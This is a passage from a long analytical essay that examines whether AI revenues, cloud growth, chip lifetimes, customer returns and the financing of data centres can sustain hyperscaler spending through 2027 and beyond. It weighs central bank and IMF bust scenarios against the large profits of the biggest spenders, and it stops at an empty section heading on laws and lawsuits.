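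But the calculation covers only one year of spending. If the companies spend $730 billion every year, each year's purchases require another $383 billion in annual revenue, and by the fifth year the total is about $1.9 trillion a year. This is why published estimates for 2030 are so much larger. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, a post in the economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings's newsletter, econjared, describes a comparison of several estimates, including their own, by Callum Williams of The Economist. The estimates ranged from $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion of extra AI revenue a year, five or six times a generous estimate of what the companies earn from AI now.

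Bain's figure is much higher, at $6 trillion a year by 2031. It expects yearly spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion and assumes that capital expenditure should stay at about a quarter of revenue, as it usually has for cloud companies. This rule is stricter than the payback method, which would require no more than about $3.9 trillion at that level of spending. Existing consumer and business services could supply up to $1.8 trillion of the $6 trillion, according to Business Standard's *Global AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion to justify data centres*. Bain assigns another $1.5 trillion or so to advertising, self-driving machines and robotics. The remaining $2.7 trillion would have to come from new products, most of which don't exist yet, in fields such as drug discovery.

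### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

OpenAI and Anthropic are the clearest test of AI revenue because they have no older business to blend it with.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | Nearly 50% | About 47% |
| Operating loss in the quarter | $10.9 billion | $567 million |
| Latest annualised revenue | $50 billion (end of November) | $81 billion (end of October) |
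| Computing commitments | About $750 billion by the end of the decade | $900.9 billion, half of it by the end of 2030 |

The quarterly revenue figures come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which warns that OpenAI and Anthropic have calculated revenue differently in the past. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports operating losses of $1.09 per dollar of revenue for OpenAI and about 3 cents for Anthropic. According to Bernstein and Cummings, both companies lost more than $1.50 per dollar of revenue in 2025.

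Annualised revenue, or the "run rate", needs more caution because a company calculates it by scaling up sales from a short period to a full year. Anthropic uses 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscriptions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Its run rate at the end of October was $81 billion, but its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is $68 billion. Growth since the summer can account for the difference, but so can a month of unusually heavy use.

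OpenAI's run rate has been even harder to establish. On September 29, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that its annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, later said it was close to $50 billion on September 30, when the quarter ended. A forecaster who accepted the September number and compared it with November's $50 billion would infer a collapse in sales that probably never happened.

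Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) carries a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's revenue run rate was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook. People close to the company largely blamed the weak reception of its GPT-6.2 model. Two flat months after a strong quarter are not much evidence about AI demand as a whole, especially since OpenAI's rivals were gaining customers. They are worse news for OpenAI's suppliers, because the company's commitments work out at around $180 billion a year, more than three times its present revenue.

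Anthropic owes about $70.7 billion under its contracts and leases, nearly all of them for computing, in the year from October 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) reports that the company earned $1.70 in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter. To keep that ratio, it would need about $120 billion of revenue over the year. If revenue stayed at October's annual rate of $81 billion, Anthropic would earn only about $1.15 for each dollar of computing, which would leave very little for staff and other expenses.

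Some of the contracts also oblige Anthropic to pay for capacity it doesn't use, while its customers have made no matching promise. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) identifies this mismatch as the main threat to Anthropic's margins if demand slows.

### Where the cloud companies' growth comes from

In the quarter to September 2026, revenue grew 48% at Microsoft's Azure, 103% at Google Cloud and 39% at Amazon's AWS, but investors were still unhappy with two of the three parent companies. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day, partly because growth in Google's search revenue had slowed from 17% to 12%. If AI answers are replacing searches, Alphabet has to subtract the lost advertising revenue from what AI brings in.

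Some of the cloud growth is money from AI developers. The growth rates don't show how much, but a rough estimate is possible. AWS and Google Cloud together took in about $48 billion in the same quarter of 2025, so their growth rates imply about $29 billion more in the 2026 quarter. Azure probably added about $10 billion. Anthropic's ratio of $1.70 implies it spent about $10 billion on computing in the quarter. OpenAI's total costs were about $21 billion. If half of that was for computing, the two developers together spent about $20 billion on it.

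They were already buying computing in 2025, though, and they rent some of it from other suppliers. The two together probably account for about a third of the three clouds' growth, but this is a guess with a wide margin of error.

The part that depends on investors is smaller. Anthropic's customers now pay for nearly all of its costs, while OpenAI's cover a little less than half. However, some of those customers are start-ups that depend on venture capital. The cloud companies also own stakes in the developers. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) lists Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon among Anthropic's large suppliers and notes that some suppliers are also investors, so some of the money they invest may return to them as payment for their services.

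Ed Zitron, one of the AI industry's harshest critics, thinks the dependence is far greater. Asianet Newsable's *Ed Zitron Calls Anthropic IPO ‘Exit Liquidity’* quotes his claim that 40% to 50% of all demand for computing would disappear without OpenAI. This can't be true of the computing that companies buy today, because AWS and Google Cloud alone took in about $77 billion in the quarter, and OpenAI's entire costs were barely more than 25% of that. The claim may be closer to the truth for contracts to build future AI capacity, in which OpenAI is one of the largest customers.

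The three cloud providers' combined annual revenue was about $155 billion higher than twelve months earlier, and OpenAI and Anthropic's was about $90 billion higher. Excluding the developers' payments to the cloud providers, the total increase was roughly $200 billion. That is around half of the $383 billion needed to pay for one year's spending, or most of the $255 billion needed if only two-thirds of the spending is for AI.

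The comparison overstates AI revenue by counting cloud growth that has nothing to do with AI, and understates it by leaving out what Meta gains from better-targeted advertising. Much of the equipment bought in 2026 isn't running yet, so its revenue should come later. But the revenue already coming in also has to pay for equipment from earlier years. On these numbers, spending is well ahead of revenue, but growth could still close the gap.

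### How long a chip earns money

Five years is a guess at how long AI equipment lasts, and each company's reported profit depends on its own guess. A company that buys $60 billion of chips and expects them to last six years records a cost of $10 billion a year. If it expects them to last three years, it records $20 billion a year, even though it paid the same amount for them.

In November 2025, Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, accused the hyperscalers of overstating how long their chips last. Burry argued that new chips appear so often that old ones last only two or three years, and he estimated that the companies would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia told analysts that its customers' schedules of four to six years matched how long they used the chips, and that chips from 2020 were still heavily used.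 The hyperscalers also disagree with each other. At the start of 2025, Meta raised the life it assumes for most servers to five and a half years, while Amazon cut its figure for some servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing so fast.

Much of the argument is about two different things, how long a chip works and how long it is worth running. A chip may work for eight years, but it is only worth running while it earns more than its electricity and upkeep cost. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and costs 60 cents an hour to run. If better chips push the rent down 20% a year, the chip stays worth running for more than five years, but at 40% a year the rent falls below 60 cents within three years.

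So the life of a chip depends on how scarce computing is. In the shortage of 2026, owners can rent out old chips profitably, which supports Nvidia's side but is weak evidence of what those chips would earn in a glut. If demand weakened, rents would fall and owners would retire chips sooner, raising the revenue needed each year to pay for them just as sales fell short. A forecast of weak demand therefore shouldn't assume that chips will last five years.

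### Whether customers get their money back

Customers will keep paying only if AI is worth the price to them. The claim that 95% of organisations got no return from generative AI is the best-known evidence that it isn't worth the price. *‘It’s almost tragic’* (Lichtenberg, 2025) described the claim's source as a sweeping MIT survey.

The claim comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by MIT's Project NANDA, but the report's finding was less sweeping. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 questionnaires from senior managers at conferences, and reviewed about 300 publicly announced AI projects. They looked for a measurable effect on profit roughly six months after a trial. Many useful tools would fail that test because few companies measure how a tool affects profit, and six months is a short time for a large firm.

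The 95% also counts organisations that never tried a tool, and they make up most of the "failures". About 60% of organisations had looked into a specialised business tool, 20% had tried one and 5% had put one into regular use, so about a quarter of those that tried one succeeded. About 40% had officially adopted general chatbots. Project NANDA develops systems for connecting AI agents, so it also had some interest in finding existing tools inadequate. The report is reasonable evidence that companies found customised AI hard to introduce in early 2025. It can't support a failure rate for the whole economy, and it came before the coding agents that produced most of Anthropic's growth.

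The US Census Bureau has a far better sample. Its regular business survey found that under 4% of firms used AI in autumn 2023 and about 10% two years later. The Bureau then broadened its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function, and the share rose to around 17%. Growth measured across the two series is therefore partly due to the change in wording. The survey also counts all firms equally, regardless of size, so adoption can look low even when most large employers are using AI. Adoption rates also don't measure spending, since a firm that reports using AI might be spending $20 a month or $20 million.

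AI has more paying users in programming than in any other field, and two studies from 2026 measured its effects there. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had told them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes per developer doubled, and the firm didn't have to undo a larger share of them. But the firm had made the number of changes a target, and developers can meet it by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

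Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). An employer that pays for AI by the amount of code it writes may therefore get much more code but a much smaller increase in sales. A 30% rise in releases could still be worth a lot, since programmers are expensive.

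The evidence is thinner outside programming. Cabot Wealth's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reviewed the customer stories in Anthropic's share prospectus and found the results impressive in software, cybersecurity and life sciences, but unimpressive elsewhere. Anthropic picked these stories to attract investors, so the weak ones suggest it had few better examples in those fields. Anthropic describes its market as the $40 trillion of work that knowledge workers do each year, and programmers do only a small part of that work.

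Customers' actual spending is probably better evidence than any survey. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 500 business customers paying more than $1 million a year in February 2026 and over 1,000 by April. By the end of September, more than 1,900 had paid at least $1 million over the previous twelve months. Few managers would approve bills of that size for long without some benefit. Still, a company can spend heavily for a year or two because its rivals do, and Bernstein and Cummings report that some firms are starting to cut back.

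### Useful AI and unprofitable makers

The companies that make AI may not earn enough to pay for it, even if customers get excellent value. Suppose two developers each spent $10 billion training similar models. Each sells 5 billion units of work at $3 per unit, and running the model costs $1 per unit. Each developer takes in $15 billion, pays $5 billion in running costs, and has $10 billion left, exactly enough to cover the cost of training.

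Now a price war cuts the price to $1.50, and demand doubles. Each developer still takes in $15 billion, but running costs are now $10 billion, so it falls $5 billion short of covering its total costs. Customers get twice as much AI for the same money. Someone who looked only at revenue and use would think the industry was healthy.

Competition of this kind has already begun. OpenAI regained business customers in 2026 partly through steep price cuts, and in October it released a model at half the price of two of its other models. Large firms such as AT&T are moving some work to open models, which anyone can download and run. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that Google's Neon model is taking market share and that Amazon's first open model, Ergo, has started well. Rivals can also train their own models on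 a leading model's answers. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, and these probably include other developers who were doing this.

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. Some prices have dropped much faster. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. If buyers always wanted the same level of ability, they would have to use 13 times as much AI each year as the year before to keep sellers' revenue from falling.

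The usual reply is that they will use more than that. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power made new uses worthwhile. Demand for AI agents may grow in the same way. A company that wouldn't pay $50 to have a program checked might have every program checked daily at $1 per check. If the price falls 13-fold and use rises 20-fold, revenue grows by 54%.

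Sales in 2026 partly fit this reply. Anthropic's run rate rose from about $9 billion to $81 billion in ten months, while the cost of a fixed level of ability should have fallen more than eightfold at Epoch's rate. But most of its customers moved to newer, more capable models instead of buying the same ability for less, and sellers can charge high prices for those models until a competitor catches up. Microsoft's higher-than-expected revenue per token also suggests that prices for the most capable models have held.

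To escape the fall in prices, a developer therefore has to keep releasing better models, and each one is expensive. The lead doesn't last long either. A popular model in September and a disappointing one in November were enough to stop OpenAI's rapid growth. Jevons's argument is a good reason to expect AI use to keep growing, but it doesn't show that developers will keep half of each dollar after running costs. If they keep only a quarter, they need twice as much revenue.

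### The sceptics and the replies to them

In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Gary Marcus (2026) recalls warning in 2023 that developers using similar methods and data would have no lasting technical advantage, so prices would fall and profits would be hard to make. He thinks this has happened. He cites a reported $10 billion cost for developing Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models, and blames AI's unreliability for customers' poor returns. He grants that AI might improve, but doubts it will improve fast enough to justify trillions of dollars of investment. He also admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected.

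Three days later, in *Game over, man?*, Marcus (2026) extended the argument to the chipmakers. Nvidia can't keep selling more chips, he reasons, if its customers don't profit from them. That is right in the long run, but the customers' other businesses or their investors can cover the losses for years.

Zitron relies more on the cost of building data centres. In June, *AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026) argued that AI needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030. Zitron estimated the construction cost at $9.5–15 trillion, based on 190 gigawatts of planned data centres at $80–100 billion per gigawatt, a figure from Nvidia's chief executive. Those inputs give $15–19 trillion. The larger problem is that developers will never build many of the data centres they announce. Bain expects at least 150 gigawatts of new capacity by 2030 for $5–6.5 trillion, which is less than half Zitron's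 cost per gigawatt. His $3 trillion is still within the range in Williams's comparison, at the top, so a reader can reject his construction estimate and still take the revenue target seriously.

People who disagree with the sceptics mostly cite company accounts. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but this included $94.3 billion of accounting charges on notes that convert into shares. When the shares rose in value, the company had to record a larger debt to the noteholders, but these charges used no cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that Anthropic's cash flow was positive by $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, and calls the company profitable. That is slightly overstated, since the company still had an operating loss of $693 million in those six months, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting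 losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). The accounts do refute the idea that a leading developer must lose a dollar or more for every dollar it earns.

Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* compares Zitron's past statements with later results. In November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue then grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. This is a good reason to discount Zitron's confidence, but weaker evidence about AI's finances, because Meta earns its money from advertising.

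Bernstein and Cummings are more moderate than either side. They expect AI to produce trillions of dollars of profit eventually, but not as soon as the spending requires. Anthropic's accounts didn't change their minds. econjared (2026), in *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO*, calculates that a $2 trillion valuation would require $519 billion of yearly revenue within five years, or growth of about 50% a year from the third quarter's level. If Anthropic reached only half that revenue, its value would also halve, and shareholders would lose $1 trillion. But $250 billion a year would still comfortably exceed the average of about $106 billion a year that it has promised to pay through 2030.

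Anthropic's share price could therefore disappoint investors even if the company can still pay for its computing. OpenAI has much less room for revenue to fall short, since its commitments already far exceed its sales. The figure to follow at both companies is revenue per dollar of computing. If Anthropic's fell from $1.70 towards $1.15, Marcus would be right about profits even if sales kept setting records.

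## Tracing how a disappointment becomes a cut in investment

Poor returns reduce AI investment only when companies choose to build less or can't raise the money to build. How quickly that happens depends on who is paying, how much they have borrowed, and what they owe one another.

### The money in late 2026

By Fitzgerald's count, the four largest spenders had more than $210 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. In January they planned to spend a little over $640 billion for the year, and by October they had raised the total to $720–740 billion.

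| | Third-quarter capital expenditure | Forecast for 2026 | Third-quarter free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | About $220 billion | Negative |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | Positive |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | Negative |

Other published totals differ mostly because they use forecasts from different dates or cover different companies. The Italian news site LaC News24 gives figures that add up to $745 billion, because it uses Microsoft's July forecast and puts Meta slightly above its own range. Bain's $780 billion covers five companies.

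Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had free cash flow of about −$45 billion in the quarter. Over the previous twelve months, the four companies' free cash flow was still positive, at $62 billion, but the twelve-month total had been $151 billion one quarter earlier. That means the latest quarter was $88 billion worse than the same quarter of 2025. Part of that decline won't recur, because Alphabet's figure included a European Commission fine and a bill for inventory.

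The companies are borrowing to cover the gap. LaC News24 reports that the four and Oracle sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds (bonds with a low risk of default) in the first nine months of the year. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that Bloomberg's count had passed $300 billion by late November. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that in the same week the Bank of England expected hyperscalers to sell just over $305 billion in the whole year, more than twice as much as in 2025. Bloomberg and the Bank probably count slightly different things. Otherwise, the three figures would mean that bond sales sped up in the autumn and then nearly stopped in December.

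The Bank has also published two figures for the hyperscalers' share of new investment-grade bonds, over 15% in the spring and about 8% in November. The second is lower because it covers bonds worldwide, while the first covers only those in US dollars, and not because the hyperscalers had cut back on borrowing.

The companies have described their 2027 spending plans without giving totals. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion between them. Bank of America forecasts that the hyperscalers, which may include Oracle, will spend up to $1.163 trillion and have a cash shortfall of about $163 billion. Goldman Sachs expects their debt to grow by $400 billion. That figure may be larger than the shortfall because companies can also borrow to pay dividends or build up cash, or because the two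 banks disagree. LaC News24 puts the interest rate at about 11%, which is hard to believe for companies with some of the best credit ratings in the world.

Analysts have repeatedly raised such forecasts. In December 2025 they expected hyperscalers to spend less than $600 billion in 2028, and by the following summer over $1 trillion, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026). Suppliers and lenders who plan around the higher forecast can now be disappointed by spending that would have exceeded the earlier one.

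### How a shortfall spreads

The process starts when income misses expectations, as OpenAI's did in the autumn of 2026. This can happen even while income is growing. The shortfall can stay limited to one company if its customers have gone to a rival, because the rival then needs the computing power. It spreads if customers in general spend less than investors assumed. Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the International Monetary Fund (IMF), fears that people will give up on AI if it doesn't raise productivity at once, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026) (roughly, "The IMF works through three endings for the AI boom"), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

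Lenders respond by asking for higher interest rates. Suppose a neocloud wants to build a $2 billion data centre with $1.6 billion of borrowed money, and expects the site to earn $180 million a year before interest. At 7% it pays $112 million in interest and keeps $68 million, a 17% return on its own $400 million. If the rate rises to 10.5%, interest takes $168 million and the return drops to 3%. That is too low to justify building, even though the company's customers are paying what they promised.

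Older projects have some protection from rising interest rates. Most AI debt so far runs for more than ten years, and a company that borrowed at a fixed rate pays no more until it needs a new loan. Lenders have also been treating stronger and weaker borrowers differently. In July the Bank of England found that investors were easily absorbing the hyperscalers' bonds, but by November it was reporting higher borrowing costs for lower-rated AI companies, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). The neocloud CoreWeave's bonds had fallen in October.

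The weakest borrowers then stop building. They had quickly come to rely on high-yield bonds, which carry a higher risk of default. AI companies made up only 1% of a leading index of US high-yield bonds at the end of 2025, but 41% of new US high-yield issuance, excluding refinancing, in the first half of 2026. A stronger company can keep the cuts from spreading by taking over the unfinished site. In the shortage of 2026, several companies would probably make offers, because a site with a power connection saves the buyer a long wait.

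If nobody takes over, suppliers lose orders. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, is especially worried about the contractors that design and build data centres. Its *Progress and peril* (2026) warns that they have weak finances and would struggle if hyperscalers cut back. Chipmakers are better protected while they have a queue of customers, because when one cancels, the next moves up. They lose that protection if many of the queued orders were inflated.

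Share prices can fall at any point in this sequence, and in 2026 they fell early. Companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November, with Nvidia leading the decline. Hedge funds that had borrowed to buy shares amplified the swings by selling to reduce their debts. But The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that major indexes were down only about 4–6% over three months and that other markets had barely reacted. A company that doesn't need to sell shares can keep building through a fall like that.

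Finally, new capital becomes scarce. AI developers and start-ups that pay for computing with investors' money have to buy less, so the cloud companies' income misses expectations and the sequence starts again. There were small signs of this in 2026. OpenAI was reportedly considering a delay to its share sale in June, partly because it feared weak demand (Semafor, *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says*, 2026). In October, two Australian data-centre companies suspended their share sales, blaming volatile markets.

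Central banks often cut interest rates when credit dries up, which would help at this point, but they have less room to do so now. Inflation is high because of the war in the Middle East, and the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes major central banks as raising rates and expected to raise them further. The Bank of England's October increase was its first in over three years.

A simple formula shows how strong this feedback has to be to cause a winter. If every dollar of cuts leads to another k dollars of cuts, and those lead to more in the same proportion, then:

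total cut = first cut ÷ (1 − k)

With k at 0.3, a first cut of 10% grows to about 14%. For the same cut to grow to 50%, k would have to be 0.8. Nobody has measured k for AI, and it surely rises when lenders are nervous, but 0.8 seems very high while computing is scarce and other buyers are waiting. A winter therefore probably needs a large first cut as well as strong feedback.

### Deals that tie the companies together

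Three kinds of financing could raise k, because they make one company's trouble expensive for others.

In circular financing, a supplier invests in its own customer. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic in turn promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's Azure, running on Nvidia's chips. At most half of the purchase could come from the two suppliers' investments, and the rest had to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors. Anthropic's customers now cover nearly all of its costs, so the deal looks much less artificial than it did at signing.

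If Anthropic had failed to find customers, Nvidia would have lost both chip orders and part of its investment in Anthropic. Nvidia also guarantees some obligations of other companies in the AI supply chain. The ECB is concerned that these deals make real demand hard to measure. The BIS adds that companies disclose the terms poorly and that a borrower might pledge the same asset to more than one lender.

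Private credit is lending by investment funds instead of by banks or through public bond markets. The OECD estimates that private credit's share of AI financing rose from 9% in 2024 to 34% in 2025. In October 2025 Meta agreed that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl would own 80% of a $27 billion data-centre campus in Louisiana. Meta kept 20% and will rent the campus when it opens. This campus and a similar project in Texas are expected to cost $41 billion in total, with outside investors providing about $33 billion. Meta's capital expenditure excludes that $33 billion, so the published totals understate how much is being built for the hyperscalers.

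Meta can leave the Louisiana campus after a few years, but it has guaranteed the investors against part of the loss if it does. Their protection depends heavily on Meta, whose finances are strong. Funds that lend to weaker tenants don't have such a strong guarantor. Individual investors have been asking private credit funds for their money back, and some funds have had to sell assets to pay them. Such a fund might stop lending to a sound AI project because of losses elsewhere. The ECB doesn't think banks have large direct exposures to AI, but banks could still lose money through their dealings with funds.

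Chips can also secure a loan, which lets the lender take them if the borrower stops paying. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against Nvidia chips in August 2023. The borrower has to repay such a loan fast enough that the debt stays below the chips' value. Suppose a lender provides $75 million against $100 million of chips, and the borrower repays equal amounts over five years. After two years the borrower owes $45 million. If the chips lose 20% of their value each year, they are then worth $64 million, which covers the debt. If they lose 40% a year, they are worth only $36 million, and the lender could lose money. If lenders all seized and sold chips in the same slump, they would push prices down further.

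So far most AI debt has paid for buildings, but companies are starting to borrow for chips too. JP Morgan estimates that chips may need over $2 trillion of funding in the next five years. In November 2026 SpaceX, which also develops AI, arranged a $32 billion debt deal to fund access to chips.

The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion. This includes leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment or energy. Alphabet's purchase commitments and future leases come to almost $1.1 trillion. Much of the $4 trillion will show up as capital expenditure in later years, so adding it to forecasts of future spending would count some of the money twice.

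### Who would have to cut first

Imagine that outside money became very expensive for everyone at the start of 2027. The times below are guesses.

| Payer | Source of money | When a forced cut would probably begin |
|---|---|---|
| AI start-ups | Venture capital | Within months |
| Specialised cloud companies | A new loan for almost every site | Within two or three quarters |
| AI labs that rely on new funding | Investors and customers | Within about a year |
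| Oracle | Software profits and heavy borrowing | In one to two years |
| Hyperscalers with other profits | Advertising, software, shopping and cloud services | Lenders alone probably couldn't force a deep cut |

Start-ups usually rent computing, so they can cut quickly, but they account for little of total investment. Specialised cloud companies could finish sites using loans they already have, but would then have nothing new to build. They might well last longer than OpenAI, which can't meet its computing commitments without new money and is in a much weaker position than Anthropic.

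Oracle is the hardest to classify. It has a profitable software business, but far more debt for its size than the other hyperscalers and a weaker credit rating. In 2025 it also agreed to supply OpenAI with a reported $300 billion of computing over about five years. A funding problem at OpenAI could therefore leave Oracle with new data centres, the loans that paid for them, and no customer able to pay the full amount for using them.

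Whether the cuts amounted to a winter would depend on the four largest spenders, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. In the third quarter, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent about $165 billion on capital projects and had a cash shortfall of about $45 billion. Without borrowing, selling shares or using their savings, they could have closed the gap by cutting that spending by about 27%, while Microsoft wouldn't have had to cut.

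Bank of America's forecast gives a similar answer for 2027. If the hyperscalers cut spending enough to eliminate the $163 billion shortfall, they could still spend $1 trillion, more than in 2026. These calculations are optimistic, because free cash flow is measured before dividends and debt repayments, and some of the expected cash has to come from AI customers. But even if their operations brought in 20% less than forecast, the companies could spend about $800 billion.

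So a halving would require the hyperscalers' managers to spend much less than they could afford. Shareholders might push them to. After the October results, Alphabet's shares plunged while Microsoft's hardly moved, and LaC News24 attributes the difference to investors rewarding companies that can pay for their own growth. Google's slowing search business could also explain Alphabet's fall, so the share moves are weak evidence that shareholders want less AI spending.

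### What the central banks and the IMF model

The three institutions that have warned most prominently about an AI bust model different things, and none of them gives a probability.

In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) warned that disappointing returns on AI could cause a sudden withdrawal of funding and a "protracted investment bust". Its model treats AI investment as a contest in which companies spend heavily because they expect only a few winners. As the contest intensifies, the industry's total payoff after investment costs shrinks, and in bad scenarios it turns negative. BIS doesn't estimate the GDP loss from such a bust.

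In a textbook version of such a contest, five companies compete for a market they expect to be worth $1 trillion, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If the other four spend $160 billion each, the fifth does best by spending $160 billion too. Together they spend $800 billion, leaving an expected surplus of $200 billion. If the market turns out to be worth only $500 billion, the industry loses $300 billion, even though every company made a sensible decision.

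For the loss estimate in the Bank of England's July report, staff assumed that US shares fall 45% over six quarters, that the extra interest companies pay on their bonds rises by 3.5 percentage points, and that the dollar weakens for a long time. UK GDP ends up 2.2 percentage points lower. Higher borrowing costs cause about half of that loss and falling share prices about a third. The Bank had already tested British banks against worse conditions, and they had coped.

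By November the Bank was more worried about how far the financing had spread. It called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought stress in one area was becoming more likely to reach others. For example, one company's difficulties can make lenders wary of similar projects. The Bank found that some private credit funds had become more selective about data centres.

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (October 2026) includes several scenarios for AI. In one, AI succeeds and growth is strong. In another, AI succeeds but suppliers can't keep up, so inflation and interest rates rise first. In the bad scenario, AI or its profits disappoint, US investment falls, Asian exports suffer, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens. *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026) reports that this would reduce world GDP by 1.1% by 2028, with US output down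 1.8%. IMF officials did not expect it to cause a global recession.

凤凰网 instead gives a fall of up to 1.3 percentage points in global growth in 2028. A fall in one year's growth is a different measure from a loss of output by a certain year, so both numbers could be right if 2027 were slightly stronger than in the main forecast. The 1.3 figure could also be the top of a range. Either way, the loss is a little over 1% of world output.

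World GDP is roughly $120 trillion, so a 1.1% loss is about $1.3 trillion. A fall in AI investment from $800 billion to $400 billion would directly account for about a third of that. The IMF's scenario is therefore large enough to include an AI winter, with the rest of the loss coming from poorer shareholders, tighter credit and lost trade. But a smaller cut in AI spending and a worse stock-market crash could produce the same total. The Bank's figure for Britain, which has few big AI companies, is larger, probably because of how severe a crash its staff assumed.

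In October the IMF also published a financial stability report, which warned that weaker AI investment would remove a source of growth that had been offsetting the war's effects, according to The Irish Times' *International Monetary Fund warns of AI-driven market correction in global economy* (2026). These institutions exist partly to warn of unlikely disasters, so their shared interest in an AI bust is weak evidence of how likely it is. Their accounts of how a bust would spread are more useful.

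### Why spending might hold up

The best argument against a forced cut is that the largest spenders earn so much from other businesses. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX made a combined net profit of $141.6 billion in the third quarter, up 21% from a year earlier. Atsi Sheth, the chief credit officer at the ratings agency Moody's, points out that the biggest hyperscalers entered this boom with plenty of cash. Most telecoms companies in 2000 had no comparable second business to support them.

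Profits look better than they should during a building boom because companies spread the cost of equipment over several years, six for Alphabet's servers. As those costs build up, record profits will be harder to repeat.

Competition also discourages cuts. A company that stops building while its rivals continue may lose customers to them and find it very hard to catch up. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, calls AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and told investors in October, "We can fund this plan." Amazon thinks its cloud business can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, so its managers would have to become much more pessimistic before they made deep cuts.

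But rival companies can still cut spending at the same time. In the five-company contest, suppose everyone learns before spending that the market is worth $500 billion instead of $1 trillion. Each company's best choice drops from $160 billion to $80 billion, and total spending halves without any company falling behind. Real companies have signed long contracts and would revise their plans at different times, so a cut would be slower and less uniform. Still, bad news that every hyperscaler believes threatens total investment much more than bad news about one of them.

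Investors are also still willing to supply new capital. Alphabet raised nearly $85 billion by selling shares in the second quarter of 2026, and SpaceX then completed the largest initial public offering up to that time. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on November 19, even though it had an operating loss and the Nasdaq's companies lost more than $4 trillion in value that week.

The sale also makes Anthropic less vulnerable. The proceeds alone exceed what it owes under its contracts and leases for the year from October 2026. Shareholders, unlike lenders, can't demand repayment if the next year goes badly.

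Anthropic's shares were unusually easy to sell, though, because the company was growing so fast and came close to covering its costs. OpenAI would be a harder test because its losses are larger and its sales have stalled. A successful share sale can also be a sign of an overheated market, because Greenwood and colleagues found a link between share issuance and crashes.

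## Allowing for political decisions and sudden shocks

A company with paying customers and plenty of cash may still have to stop building because of a court, a government or a war. Nobody can list every such event in advance, but a forecaster can estimate how the obvious ones would affect investment. To cause a winter, an event has to halve spending across the field and keep it that low for two years. Most would reduce spending much less, because they would delay projects, move them elsewhere or leave them to a stronger company.

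### Laws, lawsuits and a slower pace

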